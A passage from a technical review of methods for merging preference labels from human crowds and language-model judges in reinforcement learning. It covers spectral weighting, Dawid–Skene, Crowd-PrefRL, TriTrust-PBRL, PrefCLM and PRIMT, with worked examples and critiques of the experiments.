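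$$\text{label for a pair} = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i v_i f_i\Big)$$

In the example, the weights are proportional to 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The first is larger than the other two combined, so the best rater decides every pair and the labels are 90% accurate. Majority vote is only 83.4% accurate because the two weaker raters outvote the best one on 15% of pairs, and the best rater is right on most of those (10.8% of all pairs, against 4.2% where the weaker raters are right).

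These weights come from a matrix with 0.64, 0.16 and 0.04 on its diagonal. The actual covariance matrix has ones there, because a vote multiplied by itself is always 1. Its lead eigenvector is about 1 to 0.93 to 0.60, so any two raters outvote the third, which is just majority voting. Parisi and colleagues avoid this by first estimating the diagonal from the other entries, much as in the division above. Chhan and colleagues describe their weights simply as the lead eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The difference is small in crowds as large as theirs. For 15 raters with accuracies spread evenly from 60% to 85%, the best rater should get 3.5 times the weight of the worst, and gets about 3.1 times without the correction.

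If the developer knew each rater's accuracy $p$ exactly, the most accurate labels would come from weighting votes by the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than by skill. Skill is a good approximation to this for raters not far above chance, but it gives too little weight to experts. Suppose one rater is right 95% of the time and three others 70%. The spectral weights are 0.9 for the expert and 1.2 for the other three together. When all three contradict the expert, their label wins, even though the expert is right in 60% of these cases. Overall accuracy is 94.2%, slightly worse than using the expert alone.

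### The Dawid–Skene method

The other standard solution comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), which estimates how often clinicians make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true condition. The method describes each rater by a *confusion matrix*, which lists how likely the rater is to give each possible answer when a particular answer is correct. For preferences between two runs, the matrix contains the chance of voting A when A is better and the chance of voting B when B is better. These can differ, for instance if a rater favours whichever run comes first. The method also works with more than two answers, so raters can declare ties.

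The difficulty is circular, since estimating the matrices takes correct labels and estimating the labels takes the matrices. The method alternates between the two:

1. Start with a guess at the labels, usually the majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's confusion matrix by comparing the rater's votes with the current labels.
3. Use the matrices to calculate, for each pair, the probability that A is better.
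4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, with the probabilities as soft labels, until the numbers stop changing.

Let $q_j(l)$ be the current probability that $l$ is the correct answer for pair $j$, and let $\mu_i(c \mid l)$ be the chance that rater $i$ answers $c$ when the correct answer is $l$. As Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, write them out, steps 2 and 3 are

$$\mu_i(c \mid l) = \frac{\sum_{j:\, f_{ij} = c} q_j(l)}{\sum_j q_j(l)} \qquad\qquad q_j(l) = \frac{\prod_i \mu_i(f_{ij} \mid l)}{\sum_{l'} \prod_i \mu_i(f_{ij} \mid l')}$$

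where the sums and products run only over votes that raters actually cast. A rater can therefore skip pairs.

For the three raters above, assuming plenty of pairs and one accuracy per rater, comparing votes with the majority gives first estimates of 85%, 81% and 73%. The estimates for the weaker raters are too high because their own votes helped decide the majority. As a result, when the best rater disagrees with the other two, step 3 gives the best rater's choice a probability of only 33%. This rises to 42% in the second round and just above 50% in the sixth. After many more rounds, the estimates converge to the true accuracies and the probability to 72%. This is consistent with the abstract of the 1979 paper, which describes the procedure as "slow but sure".

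A reward model can train directly on that 72% as a soft label, but the Spectral Meta-Learner, as Crowd-PrefRL uses it, produces only hard labels.

Each round improves the fit to the votes, but the procedure can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones without being the best overall. Where it stops depends on the starting guess. Zhang and colleagues start from a spectral estimate instead of the majority vote. They prove that one round then gets close to the best accuracy any method could guarantee, provided that the raters in each of three groups are, on average, more likely to give the right answer than any particular wrong one. Parisi and colleagues also found that spectral weights were the better starting point in their tests on 17 datasets, where the raters were 33 machine-learning programs doing ordinary classification.

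### How accurate were the crowd's labels?

Chhan and colleagues tested the spectral weights on simulated raters. Each rater compares two segments by their true reward and picks the better one with a Bradley–Terry probability. The raters differ in how sharply they distinguish good segments from bad, how much more they weight the end of a segment than its beginning, and how often they make an accidental error. Drawing these three parameters at random produced raters with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, close to the range for people in an earlier study the paper cites.

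Crowd-PrefRL then drew 100 random crowds each of 7, 11 and 15 raters and had them label segments from a simulated two-legged walker. The spectral labels were more accurate than the majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. They were also more accurate than the best single rater in nearly all crowds. The advantage was largest when the raters differed most in accuracy, as expected, since equal weights are already right for equally accurate raters.

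A gain of up to four points is small for a method that needs to know who cast each vote. But once the votes are in, the method takes almost no extra work, because the weights need only a few lines of code and there are no settings to tune.

The raters' errors in this simulation are close to independent. The program draws each rater's mistakes separately, but two segments with nearly equal rewards are hard for everyone to compare, so errors still cluster on the same pairs and distort the accuracy estimates. Suppose half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and the other half are so hard that everyone guesses at random. Every rater is then right 75% of the time, but the average product of two votes is 0.5 instead of the 0.25 that independent errors would give, so the calculation estimates each rater's accuracy at 85%. The overestimate is the same for every rater, so the weights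 remain correct.

Mistakes that only some raters share do more damage. Let rater 1 be 90% accurate, and let raters 2 and 3 be 70% accurate but always vote the same way, perhaps because they learned the task from the same misleading example. Their votes agree with each other on every pair, and the division from the first example gives

$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 0.32}{1} \approx 0.10 \qquad\qquad (2p_2 - 1)^2 = \frac{0.32 \times 1}{0.32} = 1$$

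The estimated accuracy is 66% for the best rater and 100% for each of the two who copy each other's mistakes. The developer could not detect this error from the votes, because with three raters there is always a set of accuracies that fits the three products exactly. With more raters, no set of accuracies would fit all the products, and a developer could notice that. Chhan and colleagues did not simulate raters with shared misunderstandings, so their results don't show how much of the four points would remain with real raters.

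### Did better labels produce better agents?

Chhan and colleagues trained agents on three simulated locomotion tasks: a two-legged walker, a four-legged walker and a running cheetah. They used two crowds of 15 raters. The spectral labels had been about four points more accurate than the majority vote in the first crowd and about equally accurate in the second. A third set of agents trained on perfect labels taken from the true reward.

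With the first crowd, the agents trained on spectral labels earned higher returns on all three tasks than those trained on majority votes. On the two walking tasks, they came close to the agents trained on perfect labels. With the second crowd, the differences were generally smaller. We would expect this pattern if returns depend on label accuracy, so the result is more convincing than a single comparison would be.

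Chhan and colleagues think a small gain in label accuracy grows during training. Better early labels give a better reward model, which leads the agent to better behaviour, which then supplies the segments for the next session. This is plausible, and the spectral labels did have fewer errors in most sessions. But the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the direct benefit of fewer wrong labels throughout.

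The size of the advantage is harder to judge. The first crowd's gap of four points is at the top of the usual range, so a typical crowd would gain less. The researchers ran each setting ten times, dropped the two best and two worst runs, and plotted the mean and standard error of the remaining six. This is a reasonable way to keep one failed run from dominating the average, but the error bars then describe only the middle runs. If returns are roughly normally distributed, the bars are about two thirds as wide as they should be, and some smaller gaps between the curves may be noise.

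Every rater also has to label every pair. The walker and the cheetah each used up to 1,000 pairs, or 15,000 votes from 15 raters, and the four-legged robot used up to twice as many. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues measured, 15,000 votes would take 12 to 21 hours. The same effort would label 15,000 pairs once each. All the agents in the comparison learned from the same number of pairs, so it shows that spectral weights merge 15 votes better than a majority vote does, but not whether collecting 15 votes per pair was a good use of the raters' time.

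### Finding a minority

Raters can also disagree because they want different things. Parisi and colleagues earlier studied a hostile version of this problem, in which a "cartel" of classifiers colludes to push the result towards its own answer. Chhan and colleagues apply the same mathematics to raters who sincerely have a different goal.

Crowd-PrefRL simulated 15 raters watching a one-legged hopping robot. Eleven wanted it to move forward fast and four wanted it to jump high. The robot trained on an average of the two goals, and the raters compared 100 pairs of its trajectories at two points in training. After 25,000 steps, the raters' weights separated the two groups at about zero, as the theory predicts. At that stage, trajectories that went farther tended, if anything, to be lower, so the minority's votes were nearly unrelated to the majority's or slightly opposed to them.

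After 100,000 steps the separation had disappeared. The robot could now do both, and a run that was better at one was usually better at the other. The two groups still had different goals but cast the same votes, so they could no longer be distinguished by their votes.

In a larger test with 110 raters in the majority and 40 in the minority, a standard clustering method found that there were two groups and who belonged to each, using only the weights. Labels calculated separately for each group had error rates of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. A developer could use these labels to train one reward model per group, or look for behaviour that suits both. At 100,000 steps, however, the clustering found only one group.

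Disagreement between groups of raters won't necessarily fade as agents improve. The robot learned to jump because the researchers rewarded it for jumping. In normal use, Crowd-PrefRL would instead train the agent on the crowd's merged labels, which mostly follow the majority. Such an agent might never learn what the minority wanted, in which case the groups would keep disagreeing.

A weight near zero can mean that a rater is guessing or that they belong to a minority with a different view. Parisi and colleagues show that members of a minority agree with each other, which produces a second large eigenvalue, while guessers don't consistently agree with anyone. Crowd-PrefRL clusters raters using only the lead eigenvector, so it could group careless raters with sincere dissenters.

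The minority can even determine the lead eigenvector. When its votes are unrelated to the majority's, the lead eigenvector reflects whichever group has the larger sum of squared skills, with skill measured against the group's own goal. Suppose the eleven raters in the majority are each right 75% of the time. Each contributes $0.5^2 = 0.25$, for a total of 2.75. If the four in the minority are always right about their own goal, they contribute a total of 4. With enough pairs, the spectral labels would then agree with the four raters in the minority and match the majority's goal only half the time. A simple majority vote would match it on about 86% of pairs.

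### Raters who never see the same pair

If each pair gets only one label, there is no agreement to measure. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, estimate reliability anyway, by comparing each rater with the reward model. Their method, TriTrust-PBRL, adds one number $\alpha_k$ per rater to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R(A) - R(B))}}$$

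Training adjusts the reward model and these trust values together. If rater $k$'s labels usually match the rewards learned so far, $\alpha_k$ rises and those labels count for more. If the rater guesses, $\alpha_k$ tends towards zero. If the rater consistently prefers the worse run, $\alpha_k$ becomes negative, and a label for B counts as evidence for A. No two raters need to label the same pair, because all their labels train the same reward model.

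The sign problem is more dangerous here. Reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed rewards learns to do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues start with all rewards at zero and all raters equally trusted, so that the first updates follow the majority of raters. In simulations with three reliable raters and one who preferred the worse run, this found the right direction in all 200 trials, while starting from large random rewards found it in only 36%. With one reliable rater and three who preferred the worse run, starting from zero never found it.

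TriTrust-PBRL then trained agents with four simulated raters, one of whom gave reversed preferences. On a robot-arm task called Sweep-Into, its agents succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for agents trained on the true reward. PEBBLE, a widely used method that gives every label equal weight, stayed near a 0% success rate. RIME, which filters out individual labels that look wrong, ended at about half the success rate of TriTrust-PBRL. Replacing the reversed rater with one who guessed made the gaps much smaller.

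The researchers also built a version of Dawid–Skene that learns how likely each rater is to report the right answer. On a walking task with two reliable raters, two who guessed and one who gave reversed answers, this version reached a return of about 850, compared with 950 for TriTrust-PBRL. Its return then fell to around 700 near the end of training.

Few human raters are likely to prefer the worse run consistently, unless they have misread the instructions or swapped the buttons. Sincere disagreement is more common, and Hosseini and colleagues warn against using their method in that case. A rater with a different goal can look like one who consistently prefers the worse run, and the method would then use that rater's votes as evidence against what the rater wants. Crowd-PrefRL does the same whenever it assigns negative weights to a minority, although it gives the developer a chance to find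 the group first.

### Asking the crowd about single actions

In *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025), raters, called trainers, judge whether a single action in a given situation was right or wrong, instead of comparing trajectories. The agent also receives the ordinary reward from its environment, and the trainers' verdicts only help it learn faster.

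Approval from a trainer who is right with probability $C$ multiplies an action's weight in the agent's choice by $C/(1-C)$. The multiplier is 9 for a trainer who is right 90% of the time and 0.43 for one who is right 30% of the time, so the second trainer's approval counts against the action. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) tested an earlier version of the method and found that a simulated trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, once the method had estimated how reliable each was.

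That estimate comes from a procedure like Dawid and Skene's, but it also uses what the agent has learned from the environment's reward as prior evidence about which actions are good. This evidence serves as a rough answer key, so the method can estimate the reliability of a single trainer. It can also show that most of a crowd is wrong, which is impossible from votes alone. However, the method needs an environment with a usable reward, and much of the interest in preference labels comes from tasks without one.

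The 2025 paper adds a rule for choosing which actions to ask about. After each episode, the method calculates how uncertain it is that each action was the best one available, and sends only the most uncertain actions to the trainers. Erskine and colleagues tested this on small grid games and on a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chooses insulin doses. Five simulated trainers, right between 30% and 90% of the time, each responded to about 10% of requests. The table shows how much of the time each virtual patient's blood glucose was in the healthy range, averaged over the whole of training:

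| Virtual patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

Most of the improvement came from having feedback at all, and choosing the actions well added another five to eight points. The averages include the early episodes, so they measure how fast the agents learned more than how well they performed in the end.

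In the grid games, asking about the uncertain actions helped most where the agent had few ways to succeed. On the hardest of four frozen-lake maps, a maze, it raised the score for learning speed from 19.1 with random questions to 26.4. The score rose only from 38.3 to 38.6 on an easy map and from 209.2 to 209.8 in a taxi game. Erskine and colleagues suggest that when many actions are acceptable, it is uncertain which one is best, so the method selects them for questions even though the choice hardly matters.

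In a separate test on a Pac-Man game, agents that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time did badly when the true figure was lower, while agents that estimated the figure did well throughout. But when the true figure was 80%, assuming it worked slightly better than estimating it. This is a reason for developers to check a few raters against known answers if they can.

The method stores a separate value for every combination of situation and action, which limits it to small problems. All of its trainers were programs, which matters especially for the choice of questions, because Zhou and Biyik found that active querying lost its advantage over random querying when the labels came from a real crowd.

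## PrefCLM and PRIMT: merging the scores of several AI models for robot training

A vote for run A counts the same whether the judge found A far better or only slightly better. Crowd-PrefRL gives some raters more weight than others, but a rater's weight stays the same on every pair. Scores contain more information, because a judge who gives one run a much higher score than the other may be more confident in the answer. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) therefore merges scores instead of votes. Its judges are short programs written by language models.

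### Language models that write the judges

In PrefCLM, a language model reads a short description of the task and an outline of the simulator's code, then writes a Python program that scores a trajectory segment. It never sees the robot move. Ten calls to a model produce ten programs, and all ten score both segments whenever training needs a label. This takes almost no computation because the language model isn't called again, whereas GPT-4o in MOSAIC has to read every trajectory it compares.

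Wang and colleagues prompt for programs that assess the whole segment as well as each step. The usual reward function for a simulated robot scores one moment at a time, so it can't measure whether a movement is smooth. They print four programs that GPT-4 wrote for a two-legged walker. All four reward an upright posture, the right height and the right speed, but they weight these differently and add different terms. Only one subtracts 100 points if the robot has fallen by the end.

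Some of the programs contain mistakes. One program for a button-pressing task gives 30% of the score for finishing, but counts the task as finished only if the gripper's coordinates exactly equal the button's, which will almost never happen.

An expert can help remove bad programs by labelling 15 pairs of segments. PrefCLM measures the cosine similarity between each program's preferences and the expert's, and keeps the programs that exceed a threshold of 0.5 for walking and running tasks or 0.6 for robot-arm tasks. If a preference for one segment counts as +1 and for the other as −1, the similarity is the share of pairs on which the program and the expert agree minus the share on which they disagree. A program must therefore match the expert on at least 12 of the 15 pairs to pass the lower threshold and at least 13 to pass the higher one. A program that picks at random has less than a 2%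 chance of passing the lower threshold. But a program that is right 80% of the time still fails it about a third of the time, so the filter also removes some useful judges.

The coding matters because the paper otherwise writes preferences as 0 and 1. With those values, a program that always picks the second segment has a similarity of 0.73 to an expert who picks it in 8 of the 15 pairs, and it passes both thresholds.

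### Belief mass, indecision and conflict

PrefCLM merges the scores with Dempster–Shafer theory, a method for combining evidence from several sources. Each program has one unit of *belief mass* and divides it among three options: A is better, B is better, or undecided (U). Let $s_A$ be the score for A divided by the sum of the program's two scores, and $s_B$ the same for B. The masses are

$$m(U) = \varphi\,(1 - |s_A - s_B|) \qquad m(A) = s_A\,(1 - m(U)) \qquad m(B) = s_B\,(1 - m(U))$$

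The mass on U represents the uncertainty in the program's judgment. It is largest when the two scores are equal, and the parameter $\varphi$ sets how large it can be. Wang and colleagues set $\varphi$ to 0.3.

To combine two programs, PrefCLM multiplies their masses. If both favour A, or one favours A and the other is undecided, the product counts towards A. If one favours A and the other B, the product counts as *conflict*, written $K$:

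$$K = m_1(A)\,m_2(B) + m_1(B)\,m_2(A)$$

$$m_{12}(A) = \frac{m_1(A)\,m_2(A) + m_1(A)\,m_2(U) + m_1(U)\,m_2(A)}{1 - K} \qquad m_{12}(U) = \frac{m_1(U)\,m_2(U)}{1 - K}$$

The formula for B has the same form as the one for A. Dividing by $1 - K$ discards the conflict and scales the remaining masses to a total of 1. The same rule can combine the result with a third program's masses, and the order in which the programs are combined makes no difference.

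Suppose one program gives A an 8 and B a 2, and two others each give A a 4.5 and B a 5.5:

| | Scores for A and B | Belief in A | Belief in B | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 8, 2 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Program 2 | 4.5, 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Program 3 | 4.5, 5.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Programs 1 and 2 combined | | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| All three combined | | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

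A majority vote would pick B by two to one, but the fused belief is 0.68 for A, so PrefCLM labels A as better. It records only this hard label, so the reward model never receives the 0.68.

PrefCLM is also supposed to record a tie if "undecided" ends up with the most mass, but this cannot happen with $\varphi$ at 0.3. Even a program that gives both segments the same score puts 0.35 on each and 0.3 on "undecided", and combining it with other programs only reduces the mass on "undecided".

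### When the strength of a preference is informative

With only two segments to choose between, this kind of fusion is a weighted vote. The winner is the segment with the larger sum of weights, and program $k$ adds

$$w_k = \log \frac{m_k(A) + m_k(U)}{m_k(B) + m_k(U)}$$

in favour of A. The first program in the example adds 1.02, and each of the others subtracts 0.12. It would take nine such lukewarm programs to outvote the first one.

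This is reasonable if the first program is much more likely to be right. Suppose a program that gives one segment 80% of its total score is right 80% of the time, and one that gives it 55% is right 55% of the time. If their errors are independent, the best weights are the log-odds of those shares. Setting $\varphi$ to zero gives these weights and a belief of 0.73 in A. Raising $\varphi$ to 0.3 makes the weights smaller.

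Larger gaps between scores probably go with more accurate judgments in many cases. If the robot falls in one segment and walks in the other, a sensible program will give them very different scores and rank them correctly. But nothing in PrefCLM ensures that an 80% share means an 80% chance of being right. Under the prompt, the programs only have to give better performance a higher number, so each has its own scale. If the first program added 100 to every score, its 8 and 2 would become 108 and 102. The order and the gap would stay the same, but its shares would be 51% and 49%, and the panel's label would change to B.

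Low scores can give a program too much influence. If a program gives A a score of 0.1 and B a score of 0, all its belief mass goes to A, and no number of moderate programs can change the result. If a second program puts all its mass on B, then $K = 1$ and the formula divides by zero.

Dempster's rule has a related weakness when there are more options. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) discusses a well-known example by Lotfi Zadeh, in which two experts are each 90% sure of a different answer and both give 10% to the same third answer. The rule gives the third answer a belief of 100%, because it is the only one that neither expert ruled out.

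Negative scores can even reverse a preference. The walker program that subtracts 100 points for a fall might give a good segment a 2 and a segment with a fall a −98. These sum to −96, so the formula as printed gives the good segment a share of −0.02 and the other a share of 1.02. The expert's 15 labels would not reveal the problem, because the filter compares the raw scores, which are in the correct order.

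Dempster's rule also assumes independent sources, as *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* explains. But programs from the same language model can be based on the same misunderstanding of the task. In the example, nine copies of one lukewarm program would outvote the first program just as nine independent ones would.

### PrefCLM on six simulated tasks

Wang and colleagues trained three simulated walking and running robots and a robot arm that had to press a button, unlock a door or open a drawer. They used between 600 and 5,000 labels per task and ran every method five times. They compared ten GPT-4o programs with a scripted teacher, which labels pairs using the benchmark's own reward function.

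PrefCLM did about as well as the scripted teacher on most tasks and better on Button Press and Door Unlock. It didn't beat the scripted teacher on the walking and running tasks, but that teacher had an advantage there because its labels came from the same reward function that the researchers used to measure success. A simulated cheetah trained by the scripted teacher hopped on its back leg, while the one trained with PrefCLM ran on both legs. The expert's 15 labels helped most on the four-legged robot and drawer tasks, the two that the agents hadn't fully solved without them.

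The researchers also built a single-judge baseline called PrefEVO, which uses an evolutionary search to find one good program. In each of five rounds, GPT-4o writes 16 programs, and PrefEVO selects the one that best matches the expert's 15 labels. GPT-4o can also revise the selected program after seeing how well the robot performs. PrefEVO did worse than PrefCLM, even when PrefCLM used no expert labels.

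This doesn't show that ten judges are better than one, because PrefEVO also chooses and revises its programs differently. Its search could cause some of its problems, since with 80 programs and only 15 labelled pairs, a mediocre program can come first by luck. Wang and colleagues add that the robot's performance is a poor guide for revising a program, because the program affects the robot only through the reward model.

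### More programs, and fusion against majority vote

A better test of the panel keeps the method the same and changes only the number of programs. The researchers did this on two tasks with programs from GPT-4, and they also replaced Dempster–Shafer fusion with a majority vote. The table shows performance at the end of training, with the standard deviation over five runs:

| Programs | Button Press success, fusion | Button Press success, majority | Walker return, fusion | Walker return, majority |
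|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.4% ± 20.0 | – | 479 ± 27 | – |
| 3 | 37.3% ± 13.4 | 31.2% ± 8.0 | 719 ± 42 | 598 ± 71 |
| 10 | 74.8% ± 9.1 | 57.9% ± 1.6 | 847 ± 11 | 760 ± 37 |
| 20 | 64.0% ± 0.3 | 50.0% ± 3.8 | 845 ± 111 | 816 ± 14 |

Ten programs did far better than one on both tasks, even when combined by a plain majority vote. This is much stronger evidence for a panel than the comparison with PrefEVO. A single program can have a serious flaw, like the button program that almost never detects success, and nine others can compensate for it. Newer language models probably write fewer flawed programs, in which case a panel would help less.

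With fusion, going from ten to twenty programs did not improve results at the end of training. With a majority vote, the walker's return rose from 760 to 816, but success on Button Press fell from 58% to 50%. Extra programs would probably add little if programs from one model share many of their errors. With fusion, the best success rate at any point in the Button Press training rose from 82.5% to 99.5%, though a maximum partly reflects luck.

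Fusion did better than majority vote in every row. With ten programs, its lead was four to five standard errors on both tasks, which is unlikely to be due to chance. With three programs on Button Press or twenty on the walker, the lead was small compared with the variation between runs.

Some of fusion's lead over majority voting may come from ties. When ten or twenty programs split evenly, a majority vote has no winner, but fusion still picks one. Ten independent judges who are each right 70% of the time would split five to five on about 10% of pairs. A test with nine or eleven programs would have avoided ties. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how many labels were correct, so it isn't clear how much of the robots' improvement came from more accurate labels.

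Using different language models gave mixed results. A panel with one program each from GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 scored slightly higher than a panel of three GPT-4 programs on Button Press (41% against 37%) but lower on the walker (642 against 719). Weaker programs may have offset any benefit from more varied mistakes.

In a separate test on the walker, the researchers mixed GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5. Replacing one of three GPT-4 programs with a GPT-3.5 program lowered the return only from 719 to 715. Replacing two lowered it to 626, and replacing all three lowered it to 582. A single GPT-4 program reached 479, so on this task a developer with one GPT-3.5 program would have gained more from adding two more than from upgrading it to GPT-4.

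### The feeding robot

Walking and button-pressing have fairly clear goals, but people differ in how they want a robot to bring a spoon to their mouth. Wang and colleagues tested PrefCLM on this task with ten students and staff (average age 24.5) at a university in Beijing. A real robot arm fed them small spheres that represented food.

The researchers first trained the arm in simulation to reach a person's mouth. Each participant then described how the robot should behave, for example slowly and cautiously, and the language model wrote programs to match. After about two hours of further training, the participant tried the robot and commented on it, and the language model revised the programs. There were three such rounds. Because the judges are programs, PrefCLM can also use the revised programs to relabel old pairs of segments.

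At the end, each participant tried the original robot, a version trained with PrefCLM and a version trained with PrefEVO, without knowing which was which. They rated the PrefCLM version significantly higher than the PrefEVO version for both satisfaction and personalisation on a five-point scale.

Both versions received comments from the participants, so comments alone don't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the panel, since a comment can change each of the ten programs in a different way. If a participant asks for a more natural path, one program might give smoothness more weight while another starts to measure how curved the path is. But the study compared the same two methods as the simulations, so the search in PrefEVO could again be responsible. Testing a version of PrefCLM with a single program would have shown which explanation is right.

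### A single judge that looks at images

PrefCLM's programs read positions, speeds and forces, which may leave out what matters most in tasks like folding cloth or pouring water. *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a vision-language model, which can read text and images, to compare one image from each run. The model first describes how well each image meets the goal, then turns that description into a preference in response to a second prompt. If the model finds no clear difference, the method drops the pair.

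On six of seven simulated tasks, robots trained on these labels did at least as well as robots trained on labels from the true reward. They did worse on all seven when the model instead scored single images from 0 to 1. On a drawer-opening task, the reward model trained on those scores predicted zero at every step, probably because most of the scores were zero.

The vision-language model's labels were more accurate when one image showed much more progress than the other. This supports the idea behind PrefCLM that large differences are easier to judge, although the finding is about the true difference between two runs, not the difference in a judge's scores. The method is still a common baseline, and *CoRe* (2026) tested it with a newer judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

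### PRIMT: one model, two kinds of evidence

Much of the PrefCLM team later combined both kinds of judge in *PRIMT* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). PRIMT shows GPT-4o each pair of trajectories twice, once as lists of numbers and once as images. The images are *keyframes*, usually 10 to 20 per trajectory, from moments when the robot pauses, changes direction suddenly or starts a new phase of the task.

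Examples from a door-opening task show why both the images and the numbers are useful. In one pair, neither robot opened the door and the images looked alike, but the numbers showed that one gripper had moved steadily towards the handle. In another, the gripper touched the hinge side of the door instead of the handle. GPT-4o detected this from the images, but rated the two runs equal when it had only the numbers.

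The two judges are the same model, so they share its weaknesses. But they use different evidence, so they should be less likely to make the same mistake than two copies of GPT-4o that are both given the numbers.

PRIMT first merges answers within each kind of input. It asks GPT-4o about the same pair several times, with the trajectories in random order, and takes the most common answer. Each answer includes a confidence between 0 and 1. PRIMT averages the confidence of the answers that match the most common one, then averages the result with the share of answers that match. If four of five answers pick A with an average confidence of 0.9, the combined confidence is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

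This reduces random errors and exposes order bias as disagreement between the answers. It doesn't help when GPT-4o misreads an image the same way every time, because the answers will agree and the confidence will be high.

PRIMT next merges the image label with the text label, using four rules:

- If the two labels agree and at least one has high confidence, use that label.
- If they disagree, favour the image label when its confidence is high and the two runs look different.
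- If they disagree, favour the text label when its confidence is high and one run is much jerkier than the other.
- If both have low confidence, record the pair as undecided.

"High" and "different" are matters of degree, so PRIMT uses *probabilistic soft logic*, in which a statement can be partly true. Suppose the image label is A with confidence 0.85, and the runs look different to a degree of 0.8. The rule for images then supports A with strength 0.85 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.65. If the text label is B with confidence 0.7, and the runs differ in jerkiness to a degree of 0.6, the other rule supports B with strength 0.3.

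PRIMT gives each possible label a value, with the values adding up to 1, and chooses the values that violate the rules least. Here A can have at least 0.65 and B at least 0.3 without violating any rule, so the label is A. (The paper's appendix subtracts one too many in its own worked version of the image rule, which would leave that rule without any effect.)

To check the assumptions behind the two rules for disagreements, the researchers compared image and text labels against an expert's labels for 200 pairs from a button-pressing task. Image labels were generally more accurate when the runs looked more different, and text labels when the runs differed more in jerkiness. However, if both labels are wrong in the same way, the first rule accepts them.

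### PRIMT against PrefCLM and RL-VLM-F

PRIMT outperformed both PrefCLM and RL-VLM-F on all eight simulated tasks tested, two with walking or hopping robots and six with robot arms. On two of the eight tasks, it also did better than training with labels from the true reward.

PRIMT tested modified versions of the two baselines. RL-VLM-F received PRIMT's keyframes and a more detailed prompt, which should have made it a stronger single judge. PrefCLM used ten programs but lacked the expert labels that had helped it on its hardest tasks.

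PRIMT's final performance was on average 68% to 117% higher than RL-VLM-F's, depending on the benchmark. Its model fees were about 40% higher, at $80 to $124 compared with $57 to $84. The researchers estimate that 20,000 human labels for one task would cost $1,000 to $2,000. In a preliminary test with two robot arms putting a peg in a hole, PRIMT succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 33% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for labels from the true reward.

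The researchers also transferred agents from simulation to a real robot arm. PRIMT's agent lifted a block in 7 of 10 trials and stacked one in 6 of 10, while PrefCLM's lifted a block in 4 and stacked one in 2. Ten trials per task are too few to show how large the difference is.

### How much of the gain comes from merging verdicts?

PRIMT also changes which trajectories the reward model learns from, so better labels account for only part of its lead. Before training, a language model writes code that generates 200 plausible attempts at the task, so early comparisons can include a sensible attempt instead of two random movements. During training, the language model makes winning trajectories slightly worse through small changes, such as adding a hesitation before a grasp. An extra term in the loss trains the reward model to attribute the difference to the changed steps.

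Agents trained without the 200 generated attempts learned more slowly at first but ended at a similar level. Removing the altered trajectories made their final performance much worse. On a task where the robot picks up an object, $R^2$, which measures how well the learned reward matches the true one, fell from 0.84 to 0.34, compared with −0.05 for RL-VLM-F.

The most direct test of aggregation removed only PRIMT's four rules, on the door-opening and picking tasks. This version still queried GPT-4o on both kinds of input and used the extra trajectories, but it took whichever label had the higher confidence. Its agents did much worse. On these two tasks at least, a panel's confidence was not enough to decide between conflicting verdicts, and it helped to know which judge was suited to a particular pair.

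Removing the repeated questions also hurt, though less. This result is harder to interpret because using a single answer removes both the majority vote and part of PRIMT's measure of confidence.

PRIMT's labels matched the true reward more often than the labels from either reduced version or from RL-VLM-F. The comparison with RL-VLM-F is less informative because the two methods labelled different pairs. Many of PRIMT's pairs included a generated attempt, and choosing between a sensible attempt and a random movement is easy.

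Another baseline, which gave GPT-4o the numbers and the keyframes in one prompt, performed poorly. The researchers think so much input at once overwhelmed the model. This may be a reason to ask for separate verdicts and merge them, but the baseline also lacked the extra trajectories, which could account for much of the gap.

None of these tests measures how much PRIMT gains from using both images and numbers instead of just one. Measuring that would require testing a version that keeps the repeated questions and the extra trajectories but uses only images or only numbers. If that version did nearly as well as the full method, a developer could skip half of the questions to GPT-4o and the rules for merging the answers.

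## Learning how to combine language-model judges: a trained aggregator, BT-sigma and GED

PRIMT's rules for settling conflicts between judges rely on knowing in advance when images are more reliable than numbers. With a panel of ordinary language models, a developer rarely knows which judge to believe. Researchers have tried to work this out from data by training a small model to combine the judges' scores, by estimating each judge's reliability from its comparisons (BT-sigma), and by removing contradictions from the panel's comparisons (GED). These experiments all used text outputs such as summaries, chat replies and solutions to maths problems, rather than agent trajectories.

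### A small model that combines ten scores

In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) give each of ten language-model judges a rubric for one quality, such as truthfulness, clarity, conciseness or harmlessness. Each judge scores an answer from 0 to 4. A small model called the *aggregator* predicts from the ten scores how a person would rate the answer from 0 to 10.

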